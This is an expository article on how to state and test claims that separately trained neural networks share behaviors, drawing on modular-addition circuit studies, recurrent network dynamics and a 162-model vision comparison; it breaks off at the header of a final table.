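# How to Establish That Neural Networks Share a Behavior Across Architectures and Random Seeds

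## What it means to say that networks share a behavior

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer tunes the weights on examples until the function does some job well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Two training runs almost never end with the same weights, but researchers often report that separately trained networks behave alike. Their errors may follow the same curve during training, they may organize images or words internally in the same way, or they may contain the same small mechanism. A universality claim is the claim that all or most networks in a stated population show the same behavior despite differing in detail. Much research depends on such claims. Researchers analyze one network, usually a small one because small ones are easier to analyze, and hope that their findings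 hold for networks nobody has examined.

### From random numbers to a trained network

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is how the network's units are connected, apart from the values of the weights. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest architecture, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. A transformer, the design behind most language models, lets each word draw information from other words.

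The task takes the form of a loss, a single number L(θ) that grows as the network's answers on the data get worse, where θ stands for all the weights together. The learning rule then lowers the loss step by step:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Practitioners rarely compute the gradient on the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples at each step, and Adam, a popular alternative, also adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Such rules are called optimizers. The learning rate usually changes on a schedule during training, often shrinking to zero at the end.

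Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in a random order. A single number, the random seed, determines the output of the generator that produces both. Changing the seed therefore changes the starting weights, the order of the data and, in the end, the trained network. The training recipe is everything else the engineer decides, including the optimizer, the schedule, the data processing and whether to add flipped or cropped copies of the images.

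Two trained networks can have different weights and still compute exactly the same function. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that reordering the units within a layer, and reordering their connections to match, leaves a network's function unchanged. The first layer of the networks they studied has 96 channels, which allows 96! orderings, or about 10^150. A claim that two networks are the same therefore has to refer to something other than their raw weights, and the first difficulty is specifying what that is.

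### Universality in physics

The word "universality" comes from statistical physics. As a magnet is heated, its magnetization shrinks until it vanishes at a critical temperature. Similarly, when a liquid is heated under pressure, the difference in density between liquid and vapor vanishes at a critical point. Close to such a point, these quantities follow power laws. Magnetization, for example, falls as (T_c − T)^β, where T_c is the critical temperature and the power β is a critical exponent. Chemically unrelated materials can have the same exponents even though their critical temperatures differ. Physicists believe, without a general proof, that only a few broad features determine the exponents. For magnets, these are the dimension of the system, the range of the interaction and the number of directions in which each atom's magnetic moment can point. Systems that share these features form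 a universality class. A universality claim in physics therefore specifies a quantity, the features that matter and the region near the critical point where the claim holds.

### Curves, representations and circuits

Some claims about neural networks concern the course of training. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million weights to predict the next move in chess games or the next piece of a generated image. Larger networks use more computation and reach a lower loss, so their raw loss curves differ. The researchers subtracted an estimate of the loss that no amount of computation would remove, then rescaled both axes so that every curve ended at 1. The curves then lay on top of one another, a result physicists call data collapse. When the learning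 rate decayed to zero, the differences between sizes were smaller than the noise floor, the variation among runs that differ only in their seed, for much of training. However, each learning-rate schedule had its own universal curve, and in a parallel experiment with MLPs the agreement broke down when the learning rate was not adjusted for network width according to the theoretical scaling rule.

Other claims concern representations. A layer's representation of an input is the list of activations, or numbers, that its units produce. Li and colleagues trained four copies of a convolutional network on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, varying only the random initialization. The four scored between 58.65% and 58.84% on held-out images. To test whether the networks had learned the same internal features, the researchers matched each unit in one network with the unit in another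 whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. A core of features appeared in both networks, while some rarer ones appeared in only one. The units also tended to span the same low-dimensional spaces, but with different individual directions.

A third kind of claim is about mechanism. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, often just one neuron, and a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Its universality hypothesis is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The main example is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at a particular orientation. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the weights from simpler curve detectors to such a neuron are arranged along a curve, so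 a person can work out the algorithm by looking at them. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image classifiers with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50.

They also called this evidence "anecdotal" and said that stronger evidence would require characterizing several features, showing that the same features form in many networks, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Correlated activations are not enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. Li and colleagues' matching method is open to this objection.

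Evidence for one sort of claim therefore does not transfer to another. Li and colleagues' networks matched in accuracy but differed in some of their features. Two models can also share some properties of their circuits and not others. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two language models for computer code on two languages and found that the models had circuits for the same concepts but differed in the depth at which processing happened and in how the circuits built up over the layers. With only two models, the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training data or initialization.

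### Strong and weak universality

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have split the universality hypothesis into two versions to account for networks that agree only partly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that networks share underlying principles, but each network implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

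Their experiment illustrates the difference most clearly. The task is addition on a clock with 113 hours. Given a and b, the network must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. Earlier work had found that networks give each candidate answer c a score built from terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where k is a whole number. For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the cosine equals 1, its maximum, whatever k is. Any k from 1 to 56 therefore gives a working circuit, but the margin is small, because for every k some wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Adding terms for several values of k widens the margin, because different wrong answers score close to 1 for different k, while the right answer scores 1 for all of them. The task does not determine which values of k to use.

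Chughtai and colleagues showed that this trick is a special case of a method that works for any finite group, meaning a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. Each group has a fixed set of irreducible representations, which are ways to write its elements as matrices. ("Representation" has a different meaning here than in the previous paragraphs.) The network converts its two inputs to matrices, multiplies them and uses the product to find the answer. On the shuffling task, the network that the researchers analyzed used two of the six nontrivial irreducible representations, which accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its output scores. Networks of different architectures, trained on various groups, used the same general method. Which representations they used, how many, and in what order they learned them varied with the seed and the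 training settings. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Surveys have since adopted both terms but define them somewhat differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) stays close to the wording above, calling the recurrence of the same features and circuits strong universality and convergence on analogous solutions weak universality. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserve "strong" for the convergence of internal representations on one canonical form. They count recurring algorithms and computational patterns as weak universality, even when the networks encode them differently. They judge the weak version better supported, and note that recent studies found the similarity scores behind the strong version to be fragile. Under the 2024 definition, finding the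 same curve detectors in four architectures supports strong universality, but Barez and colleagues cite *Zoom In* among the evidence for the weak kind. The labels are useful shorthand, but readers still have to check which definition a paper uses.

The strong version also leaves open what counts as the same feature. Activations of a layer with d units are points in a d-dimensional space, and two networks might have the same arrangement of points except for a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which compares small transformers trained from different seeds, proposes that this is the normal situation and that feature directions from two seeds match only after a suitable rotation. Whether these are the same features depends on the criterion of sameness, the rule by which two networks count as showing the same behavior. The paper criticizes the hypothesis in *Zoom In* for lacking an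 operational specification of this kind.

### Why there might be something to share

Simon and colleagues argue that a physics-like theory of training is emerging, and universality is one of their five lines of evidence. They use the word broadly, for several kinds of similarity. Convolutional networks and transformers reach similar accuracy on images once computation, data size and training recipe match. More surprisingly, image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into nearly the same picture. Learned representations are also similar across seeds, widths and architectures, and even between vision and language models. Universality matters to Simon and colleagues because behavior common to many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common, and so should be simpler to describe than any one of them.

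The common factor among the systems may be their data. The "no free lunch" theorem rules out any learning strategy that generalizes on completely arbitrary data, so the success of similar networks on photographs, sound and text implies that these kinds of data share some structure. As examples, Simon and colleagues note that many images and sounds have power-law spectra, and that word frequencies in many languages also follow a power law. They suggest that such regularities may ultimately explain why representations agree. If so, someone who compares trained networks is partly studying the world that produced the data.

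The suggestion is plausible, but the paper does not treat it as settled and reports other explanations that hold in simplified settings. In networks with random, untrained features, averaging over a great many features is enough to produce agreement. In deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps, SGD itself provably steers different runs to similar representations. These accounts predict different things. If the optimizer is responsible, agreement should weaken when the optimizer changes. If the data are responsible, agreement should survive a new optimizer but weaken with new data. Simon and colleagues add that nobody knows the full range of settings in which representations converge, and that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure of similarity. They list identifying the "representation universality classes" as an open problem. Nobody can yet name the features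 that put a neural network in its class, the way physicists can for a magnet.

### A claim with four slots

Until someone can, the claim itself has to carry the information. A universality claim is complete when it fits this sentence:

**Networks in population P, trained under conditions C, show behavior B within tolerance T.**

P is the reference population, all the networks the claim is about, including any that nobody has trained or tested. C is the training recipe, including the data and optimizer. B is the curve, representation or circuit in question, together with a way of measuring it. T is the largest difference at which networks still count as sharing B.

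Many published statements do not fit this form. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, state the hypothesis as "similar neural networks trained on similar data will naturally form similar internal computational circuits". This is fine as a motto for a research program, but an experiment could not contradict it as written, because it leaves P and T empty and only half fills the other two slots, as a comparison with the result of Qiu and colleagues shows.

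| Slot | Sawant and Krejčí | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| P: population | "Similar" networks; no architecture or size | Three-block transformers, about 10 to 80 million weights |
| C: conditions | "Similar data"; no optimizer, schedule or length of training | Chess games or generated images; Adam; settings scaled with width by a stated rule; near-optimal training length for each size; learning rate decaying to zero |
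| B: behavior | Circuits, but not which ones or how to detect them | Loss curve with both axes rescaled to end at 1 |
| T: tolerance | "Similar" | Spread across sizes below the spread across seeds, for a final stretch of up to half of training |

Two clock-arithmetic networks with the same architecture and dataset but different seeds may use different values of k. Someone who takes "similar circuits" in the vague sentence to mean the same k will say that the pair refutes the hypothesis, while someone who takes it to mean the same trigonometric method will say that the pair confirms it. No further experiment can settle the disagreement, because it is about B and T rather than the networks.

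Specifying the behavior and the networks that share it makes a claim narrower, and this can be deliberate. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons that activate on the same inputs in language models trained from five random initializations, with the same architecture and data. The paper used these conditions because they were the most favorable for finding agreement, so the result would give a rough upper bound on the agreement to expect when the architecture or data also change.

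## Deciding what counts as the same behavior

To fill in B and T, a researcher first has to choose a level at which to compare networks. The coarsest level is accuracy, the share of inputs that a network gets right. A finer level is individual predictions, the answer a network gives to each input. Researchers can also compare internal geometry, which describes which inputs produce activations that are close together and which produce activations that are far apart. If the networks read their input step by step, researchers can compare their dynamics, the way activations change from one step to the next. Another level is the algorithm, the series of operations that leads from input to output.

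Two networks can agree at one level, such as overall accuracy, and still differ at another, such as which inputs they classify correctly. Suppose two classifiers each label 90% of a set of photographs correctly. Both are right on 90% of the set if they fail on the same photographs, but on only 80% if they never fail on the same one. The minimum overlap is smaller when accuracy is lower. Two of the ImageNet networks in the previous section, with accuracies of 58.65% and 58.84%, could in principle both be right on as few as 17.5% of the photographs.

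Two networks that never make a mistake give the same answers, but they can differ internally. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes three idealized networks for modular arithmetic, built from cosine waves, square waves or a mixture of the two, and proves that all three reach perfect accuracy as their width goes to infinity.

### Recurrent networks with different geometry and similar dynamics

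The relation between geometry and dynamics is easiest to see in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and update an internal state at each step. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on three tasks from neuroscience. They combined four architectures, two activation functions (the nonlinear function inside each unit), three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations with 30 seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task, and all of them reached low error.

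In one task, the network had to remember whether the last nonzero signal on each of three channels was +1 or −1, so there were eight possible memories. The researchers measured geometry with a similarity score based on finding a linear transformation that aligns two networks' activations. Networks clustered by architecture and by activation function on this score.

To study the dynamics, the researchers looked for fixed points, which are states that the update rule leaves unchanged. Nearby states return to a stable fixed point but can move away from an unstable one in at least one direction. A representative network stored the eight memories as eight stable fixed points, and unstable fixed points between them routed the state from one memory to another. The researchers then represented each network as a graph of its fixed points. They started the state near each fixed point 100 times to estimate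 the probability of moving to each of the others. These graphs were much more similar across architectures and activation functions than the geometry was.

The other tasks mostly fit this pattern. Networks that generated a sine wave of a requested frequency had one fixed point per frequency, and the arrangement of these points did not vary systematically with architecture. Networks that added up one noisy signal while ignoring another had fixed points spread roughly along a line. The topology, or how these points connect, did not cluster strongly by architecture, but it did cluster by activation function. The simplest architecture also kept its running total along a single direction of its state space, while the more elaborate ones used many. Maheswaranathan and colleagues regard these solutions as essentially one strategy, which is reasonable if the number of directions does not matter to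 the claim.

Similar geometry did not guarantee similar function either. On the inputs of the adding task, a trained and an untrained network that both used ReLU (an activation function that sets negative values to zero) were on average more alike than two trained networks with different activation functions. An untrained network cannot do the task, so the similarity score reflected something other than the solution.

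The graph comparison behind the result on dynamics works only for networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those with an unusual number, less than 10% of the population. This weakens the result because the discarded networks differed in exactly the property under study. A claim about the whole population should count them as failures.

### Five ways for circuits to correspond

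The same problem arises with circuits in language models. An attention head is the part of a transformer that determines how much each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on each earlier one. A circuit found in one model might consist of head 1 in layer 3 and head 2 in layer 4. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so these labels don't identify the corresponding heads in another model, even one with the same architecture and training data. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes on which circuits could correspond instead, each permitting a different kind of claim.

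| Axis | What has to match | Form of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Heads that do X exist in all these models |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | Heads that do X appear after 2 billion tokens in all these models |
| Positional | Its layer, absolute or relative to the model's depth | Heads that do X sit halfway through the layers of all these models |
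| Relational | How it interacts with other components | Heads that do X sit in the layer right after heads that do Y |
| Configurational | Its geometry, for example in weight space | Heads that do X always occupy region Y of weight space |

Trott considers function the minimum standard and probably the only strictly necessary one. He replies to the objection that function is enough by arguing that the other axes are still informative. Two circuits that do the same job may appear at different times in training, and that difference may be traceable to some other difference between the models. Matches on several axes also make it more plausible that the circuits are the same. But a match on one axis is no evidence for a match on another. In Trott's experiment, heads that attend to the preceding token appeared at consistent times across seeds but in less consistent places.

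A statement such as "induction heads are universal" should specify which properties the heads share across models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. Trott cites evidence that such heads correspond across models in function, timing, relative position and relation to other heads. Evidence of a shared function alone does not show which layer to search for the head in another model.

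### Modular addition: one algorithm or several

Modular addition, the clock arithmetic of the previous section, is the task where researchers have argued most about whether networks learn the same algorithm. It has few enough inputs to check them all, and many networks solve it perfectly, so accuracy cannot show whether their algorithms are the same.

Chughtai and colleagues varied the group, the architecture and the seed, and counted networks as alike if they used the general matrix method, even with different representations. In the network they analyzed most closely, they looked for the method in the output scores, weights and hidden activations, and also tested for it by deleting components. Of the 120 dimensions available, the tables that encode the inputs and outputs of the shuffling task used 17, exactly the number that the network's two irreducible representations require. When the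 researchers kept only the part of the output scores that the theory predicted, the loss on unseen examples fell by 70%.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied a stricter criterion to addition modulo 59. It compared two one-layer transformers, one with ordinary learned attention and one with attention fixed at a constant. Both networks placed each number a on circles, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k, but they appeared to use the circles differently.

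In the "clock" algorithm, the network multiplies coordinates of the two points, which adds their angles. In the "pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points, which lands somewhere inside the circle:

(point a + point b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum modulo 59 land on one line through the center, so the network can find the sum by working out which slice of the pizza contains the average. For each candidate answer c, the two algorithms give the scores

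clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor can make different sums hard or impossible to distinguish on a single circle. On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, the pairs 3 + 9 and 4 + 10 have different sums, but both average to the exact center. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor can still fall to sin(π/118), or about 0.027, so the correct answer scores barely higher than the others. Several circles with different values of k can compensate, because the factor is small for different pairs on each circle.

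Zhong and colleagues tested for this by keeping one circle of the constant-attention network and removing the rest. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, with no correct answers at certain values of a − b. With three circles, it was 91.4%. The learned-attention network showed no such dependence on a − b, and its accuracy with three circles was 100%. Zhong and colleagues also measured distance irrelevance, which compares the variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b to its variation over all pairs. It is low for a pizza, and was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with learned attention. Another measure, gradient symmetricity, tests whether small changes to the two inputs' encodings affect the scores in the same way, as they should if the network only averages the encodings. It was 99% with constant attention and 33% with learned attention. They concluded that small changes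 in architecture and training settings can produce qualitatively different algorithms from the same data. They also reported sharp transitions between the two algorithms as width and attention strength varied.

Two later papers dispute this by describing the networks more coarsely. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) bases its description on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 is in both sets.

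A prime such as 59 cannot be split up this way, so the paper introduces approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that produce almost the same response in a neuron. For example, one of the frequencies in Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network is k = 17. Since 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1, adding 7 shifts the wave by only 1/59 of a cycle. A neuron that peaks at 20 therefore has a wave height of 1 at 20, 0.994 at 13 and 27, and −0.24 at 21. It narrows the answer down to 20 and numbers a few steps of 7 away. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the correct answer is the number that the sets share. Clocks and pizzas both count as implementations of this scheme.

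McCracken and colleagues varied the depth from one to four layers, the architecture (MLPs and transformers with constant or learned attention), the modulus, the learning rate and the weight penalty. For the main fits, they trained ten seeds at each combination of learning rate and weight penalty. They fitted waves to the input of each neuron, replaced the neurons with the fits, and checked whether the network still answered everything correctly, which it did over much of the range. In the first layer, the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* of the same frequency was enough for every architecture. Deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

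They also counted frequencies. Their theory predicts that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus n is enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With ln n frequencies chosen at random (about 4 for n = 59), the right answer has about a 50% chance of outscoring every wrong answer by 15% of the maximum score. In networks that learned their own input encodings, the number of frequencies did grow logarithmically with n.

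Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, kept the modulus at 59 and varied how the network combines its inputs. Besides the two kinds of attention, they trained an MLP that adds the encodings of a and b and one that concatenates them, placing them side by side. They start from the same form for the input of a first-layer neuron:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

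If φ = ψ in every neuron, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency depend on only two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. Plotting these quantities for all pairs (a, b) fills a disc, the pizza. If φ and ψ vary independently, the inputs depend on all four of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for a and the other for b.

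The researchers downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and found a disc in both kinds of attention network, including the supposed clock. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the group of neurons they examined. The concatenating MLP had a torus. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded the pair (a, b) to which each neuron responded most strongly. The distributions for the two kinds of attention differed by 0.02 or 0.03 on a scale where identical distributions score zero, compared with at least 0.17 for any comparison with the concatenating MLP. The small difference between the two kinds of attention was still statistically significant. They also differed on Zhong and colleagues' gradient symmetricity, by a distance of 0.775, which the researchers' table labels a "very strong difference".

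The verdict therefore depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Constant attention | Learned attention | Concatenating MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First layer forms a torus or a linear projection of one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First layer forms a disc | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Gradient symmetricity | High | Wide range | Low |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues favor the criterion in the second row. They point out that a disc is a flattened torus, so all the architectures use one family of shapes. They conclude that Zhong and colleagues' networks are no longer a counterexample to universality, which is correct if universality is defined by that family of shapes. But the measured differences between the networks remain, and someone who defines an algorithm by its response to a − b can still say they implement two algorithms.

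### When a description is too coarse

Any two networks that solve the same task share at least one description, "solves the task", so someone who chooses the description after seeing the results can always find universality. The modular-addition papers come close to this in places. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all their networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle, through different intermediate steps. But a pair of numbers on a clock is a point on a torus, and their sum is a point on a circle, so this map is just modular addition, the task the networks were trained to do.

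The approximate coset has a similar problem. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, and their definition even allows the set to stretch all the way around the clock. So saying that the neurons use approximate cosets adds nothing to saying that they are sinusoidal. The evidence comes from the sine-wave fits, which could have turned out differently, since networks built from square waves also solve the task. The tolerance for these fits matters too, because the best-fitting sine wave already explains 8/π², or about 81%, of a square wave's variance.

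One safeguard is to fix the criterion before looking at the networks. McCracken and colleagues say they first expected exact cosets, then broadened the idea to approximate cosets after seeing that many frequencies did not divide the modulus. Revising a hypothesis like this is ordinary science, but the revised version has to be confirmed on new networks. Testing their conjecture that networks trained on other groups will also use approximate cosets would be a suitable way to do that. In a smaller project, a researcher can develop the criterion on some seeds, write it down with its tolerance, and apply it unchanged to others.

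It also helps to name a trained network that solves the task but would fail the criterion. This is easy when the criterion is a logarithmic number of frequencies. An MLP with one hidden layer and no learned encoding of its inputs uses every available frequency, 29 for n = 59, while the other networks use a handful. It is harder when the criterion is "a torus or a linear projection of one". The first layer of an MLP takes weighted sums of its inputs, so once the encodings are circular, algebra guarantees a projection of a torus. The same holds with constant attention. Only learned attention could produce something else, by multiplying the encodings as a true clock does, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that true clocks do not arise naturally in practice. They could not have known this result for learned attention in advance.

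Untrained networks are also a useful control. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) trained two kinds of network to perfect accuracy on modular addition and computed a rank from each network's table of derivatives. For a modulus of 5, the rank was 100 in an ordinary MLP and 4 in a network designed to share structure across the numbers. Each architecture had the same rank with random weights, so the measure reflected the architecture, and the paper does not treat the ranks as evidence of learned structure.

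Finally, the shared description should predict something that does not follow from success at the task. The pizza formula predicts which pairs of numbers a network will get wrong when only one circle is left, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed this. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also reports that in wide networks, the phases of neurons that share a frequency are spread evenly around the circle, although the paper's analysis requires less than this for the network to work. The eight stable fixed points in the recurrent networks are weaker evidence because the task nearly requires them. A network that has to hold any of eight memories for an unpredictable time needs eight lasting states of some sort. The routes between the memories are more informative because the task constrains them less.

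A defender of the coarse descriptions can reply that the purpose of universality is to ignore detail, so differences in detail between clocks and pizzas don't count against it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues make a comparison with physics, where water and magnets share a universality class and physicists can calculate its exponents from the simplest member. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which is the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list.

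The reply is right about coarseness, but the physical example also shows that a coarse description must still distinguish between cases. Critical exponents differ between universality classes, so having a critical point does not determine their values. Similarly, the logarithmic count of frequencies ignores which frequencies a network uses but still separates some successful networks from others. It also estimates how many frequencies a network will use for an untested modulus. The count does not predict which sums a network will get wrong if someone deletes one of its circles, so the difference between a clock and a pizza still matters there.

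## Stating which networks the claim covers

A researcher who has fixed the behavior and the tolerance still has to specify which networks the claim covers. Summaries of research often leave this out. *Generics in science communication*, a study of how people interpret research conclusions, looks at "bare generics" such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Readers could take this to mean all patients, most patients or the average patient. "Vision networks learn curve detectors" is ambiguous in the same way. "The four networks we examined had learned curve detectors" is precise, but few people care about only those four networks.

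"All networks" can mean at least four things. It can mean the networks the researcher tested, or the networks people now train, including unreleased ones. It can also mean every network in a design space, which is a list of design choices with the permitted values of each, or every network that satisfies a theorem's assumptions.

| Range of "all networks" | Evidence needed | Effect of one exception |
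|---|---|---|
| Networks tested | A measurement of each | "All" becomes "all but one" |
| Networks people now train | A random sample of them | "All" is false, though "most" may still be true |
| A design space | Networks drawn at random from the space | "All" is false, and the estimated share of exceptions rises |
| Networks that meet a theorem's conditions | A proof, and a check that the networks of interest meet the conditions | The proof has an error, or the network does not meet the conditions |

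A claim about the networks people now train also needs a date, because engineers keep changing how they build and train them. A theorem doesn't go out of date, but its conditions may exclude every network in use. For example, the proof that SGD leads deep linear networks to similar representations does not cover nonlinear networks, and practically all working networks are nonlinear. Similarly, a finite network that makes mistakes does not contradict a theorem about accuracy as width goes to infinity.

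### Samples and populations

Someone who studies GPT-2, an early language model, to learn about language models in general has a sample of one. A researcher who only wants to map GPT-2's circuits does not need a population of models, but Trott argues that most interpretability research aims to learn about models in general. He defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data, so a population can vary in any of the three. He adds that nobody has clear principles for what would make a sample of language models representative.

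Tal Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* (2020) that a verbal hypothesis and the statistical model used to test it must refer to roughly the same set of hypothetical observations, and that many psychological studies do not meet this condition. A study of networks does not meet it if the conclusion is about architectures in general but the statistics only account for variation among seeds.

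In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described a classic case, which he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers would measure how a sample of people responded to a sample of words, then draw conclusions about people and words in general. Their tests treated the people as a random sample but the words as if they were the only words of interest. If one condition happened to contain a few difficult words, the difference between conditions would reappear with every new group of readers and look like a solid result. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, tests that average over either words or people can produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

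The usual remedy is a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates variation among people and variation among stimuli separately. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains that the stimuli in an experiment are only a sample of those the conclusion is meant to cover. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would distrust a brain-imaging study that compared five highly variable subjects with five others, yet many make essentially the same mistake with their stimuli.

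In research on networks, architectures can play the role of Clark's words. Suppose that some score varies among architectures with a standard deviation of 5 points, and among seeds of one architecture with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher trains 100 seeds of each of three architectures and averages the score over all 300 networks. As an estimate of the average over architectures in general, this has a standard error of

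√(5²/3 + 1²/300) ≈ 2.9 points

Treating the 300 networks as independent draws gives √(26/300), or about 0.3, which is ten times too small. Extra seeds hardly help, because only more architectures can reduce the first term. The photographs or texts used to compare networks are also a sample, so a conclusion about inputs in general has to allow for variation among them.

### A study of 162 vision models

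Most comparisons across architectures use a convenience sample of downloaded models, chosen because they were easy to obtain. Developers tend to release models that work well and rarely publish failed runs or abandoned designs. Trott notes that, with some exceptions, the available models reflect particular research or commercial interests and do not represent the distribution of possible models.

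Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied one of the largest such samples. They took most of their 162 models from an earlier comparison of vision models with brains and added six. The sample has 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers (networks that use MLPs to combine information across the parts of an image) and 3 hybrids. One of the networks is an untrained baseline, and about a third belong to one convolutional family, ResNet.

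For each model, the researchers recorded the activations just before the output layer for 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. They used these activations to compute the similarity of every pair of photographs, then decomposed the table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. For example, one dimension might have high weights for animals and another for red objects.

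To compare two models, they paired off the dimensions one to one and computed the squared cosine similarity of each pair. This equals 1 if the two lists of weights are proportional and 0 if no photograph has a positive weight in both. Because unrelated dimensions also overlap to some extent, the researchers shuffled the photographs 1,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as the chance level *a*. They then converted the raw score *s* to

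(s − a)/(1 − a)

and replaced negative values with zero. A dimension's universality is the average of this adjusted score over the other 161 models.

The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. The realistic maximum is below 1, because decomposing the same model twice from different random starting points gives somewhat different dimensions. The median agreement between such repeats was 0.84, and the most universal dimension reached 64% of that ceiling. Mahner and colleagues note that the ceiling would probably be lower if they had also retrained the models. Random noise put through the same procedure scored 0.030 on average, compared with 0.196 for the models.

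These scores depend on which models are in the set. A dimension that matched perfectly among all the convolutional networks and was absent from every other model would score 98/161, or 0.61, higher than any dimension in the study. In a set with equal numbers of the four architectures, it would score about 0.25. An average also doesn't show how many models share a dimension. A score of 0.54 could come from a moderate match in every model or a perfect match in about half of them, and only in the second case would some models clearly lack the dimension.

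Untrained networks show even more clearly that the score depends on the set of networks compared. The researchers gave random weights to the 79 distinct architectures in their collection. The dimensions of these networks scored an average of 0.047 when compared with the 162 trained models, but 0.223 when compared with one another, slightly more than the trained models' own average. By this measure, untrained networks agree with one another about as much as trained ones do, although on different dimensions.

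Mahner and colleagues checked whether their results depended on particular models. They drew 1,000 random subsets of 32 models and ranked the models by average universality in each. The median correlation with the original ranking was 0.97. When they scored each model only against models from other architectural families, the correlation with the full scores was 0.83. That correlation makes it unlikely that the universal dimensions are mostly confined to one architecture, as in the hypothetical case above. Switching to photographs of cluttered scenes gave a correlation of 0.81.

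These checks test whether the ranking is stable within the set. Every subset comes from the same 162 models, so the checks can't show what would happen with kinds of models that the set lacks. The researchers acknowledge that their set favors systems suited to tasks humans find useful and may not represent all possible visual representations. This matters for one of their main results. After viewing the photographs weighted highest on a dimension, people judged 80% of the highly universal dimensions to be wholly or partly about the meaning of the objects. Models with more universal dimensions also predicted human similarity judgments better (r = 0.76). Vision in general may favor such dimensions, but developers may also have selected for them by training models on categories that matter to people.

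The study also compared groups of models that differed mainly in one design choice. In the table, ω² estimates the share of the variation in universality that the choice accounts for, and *g* is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Design choice | Models compared | Number | Effect | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
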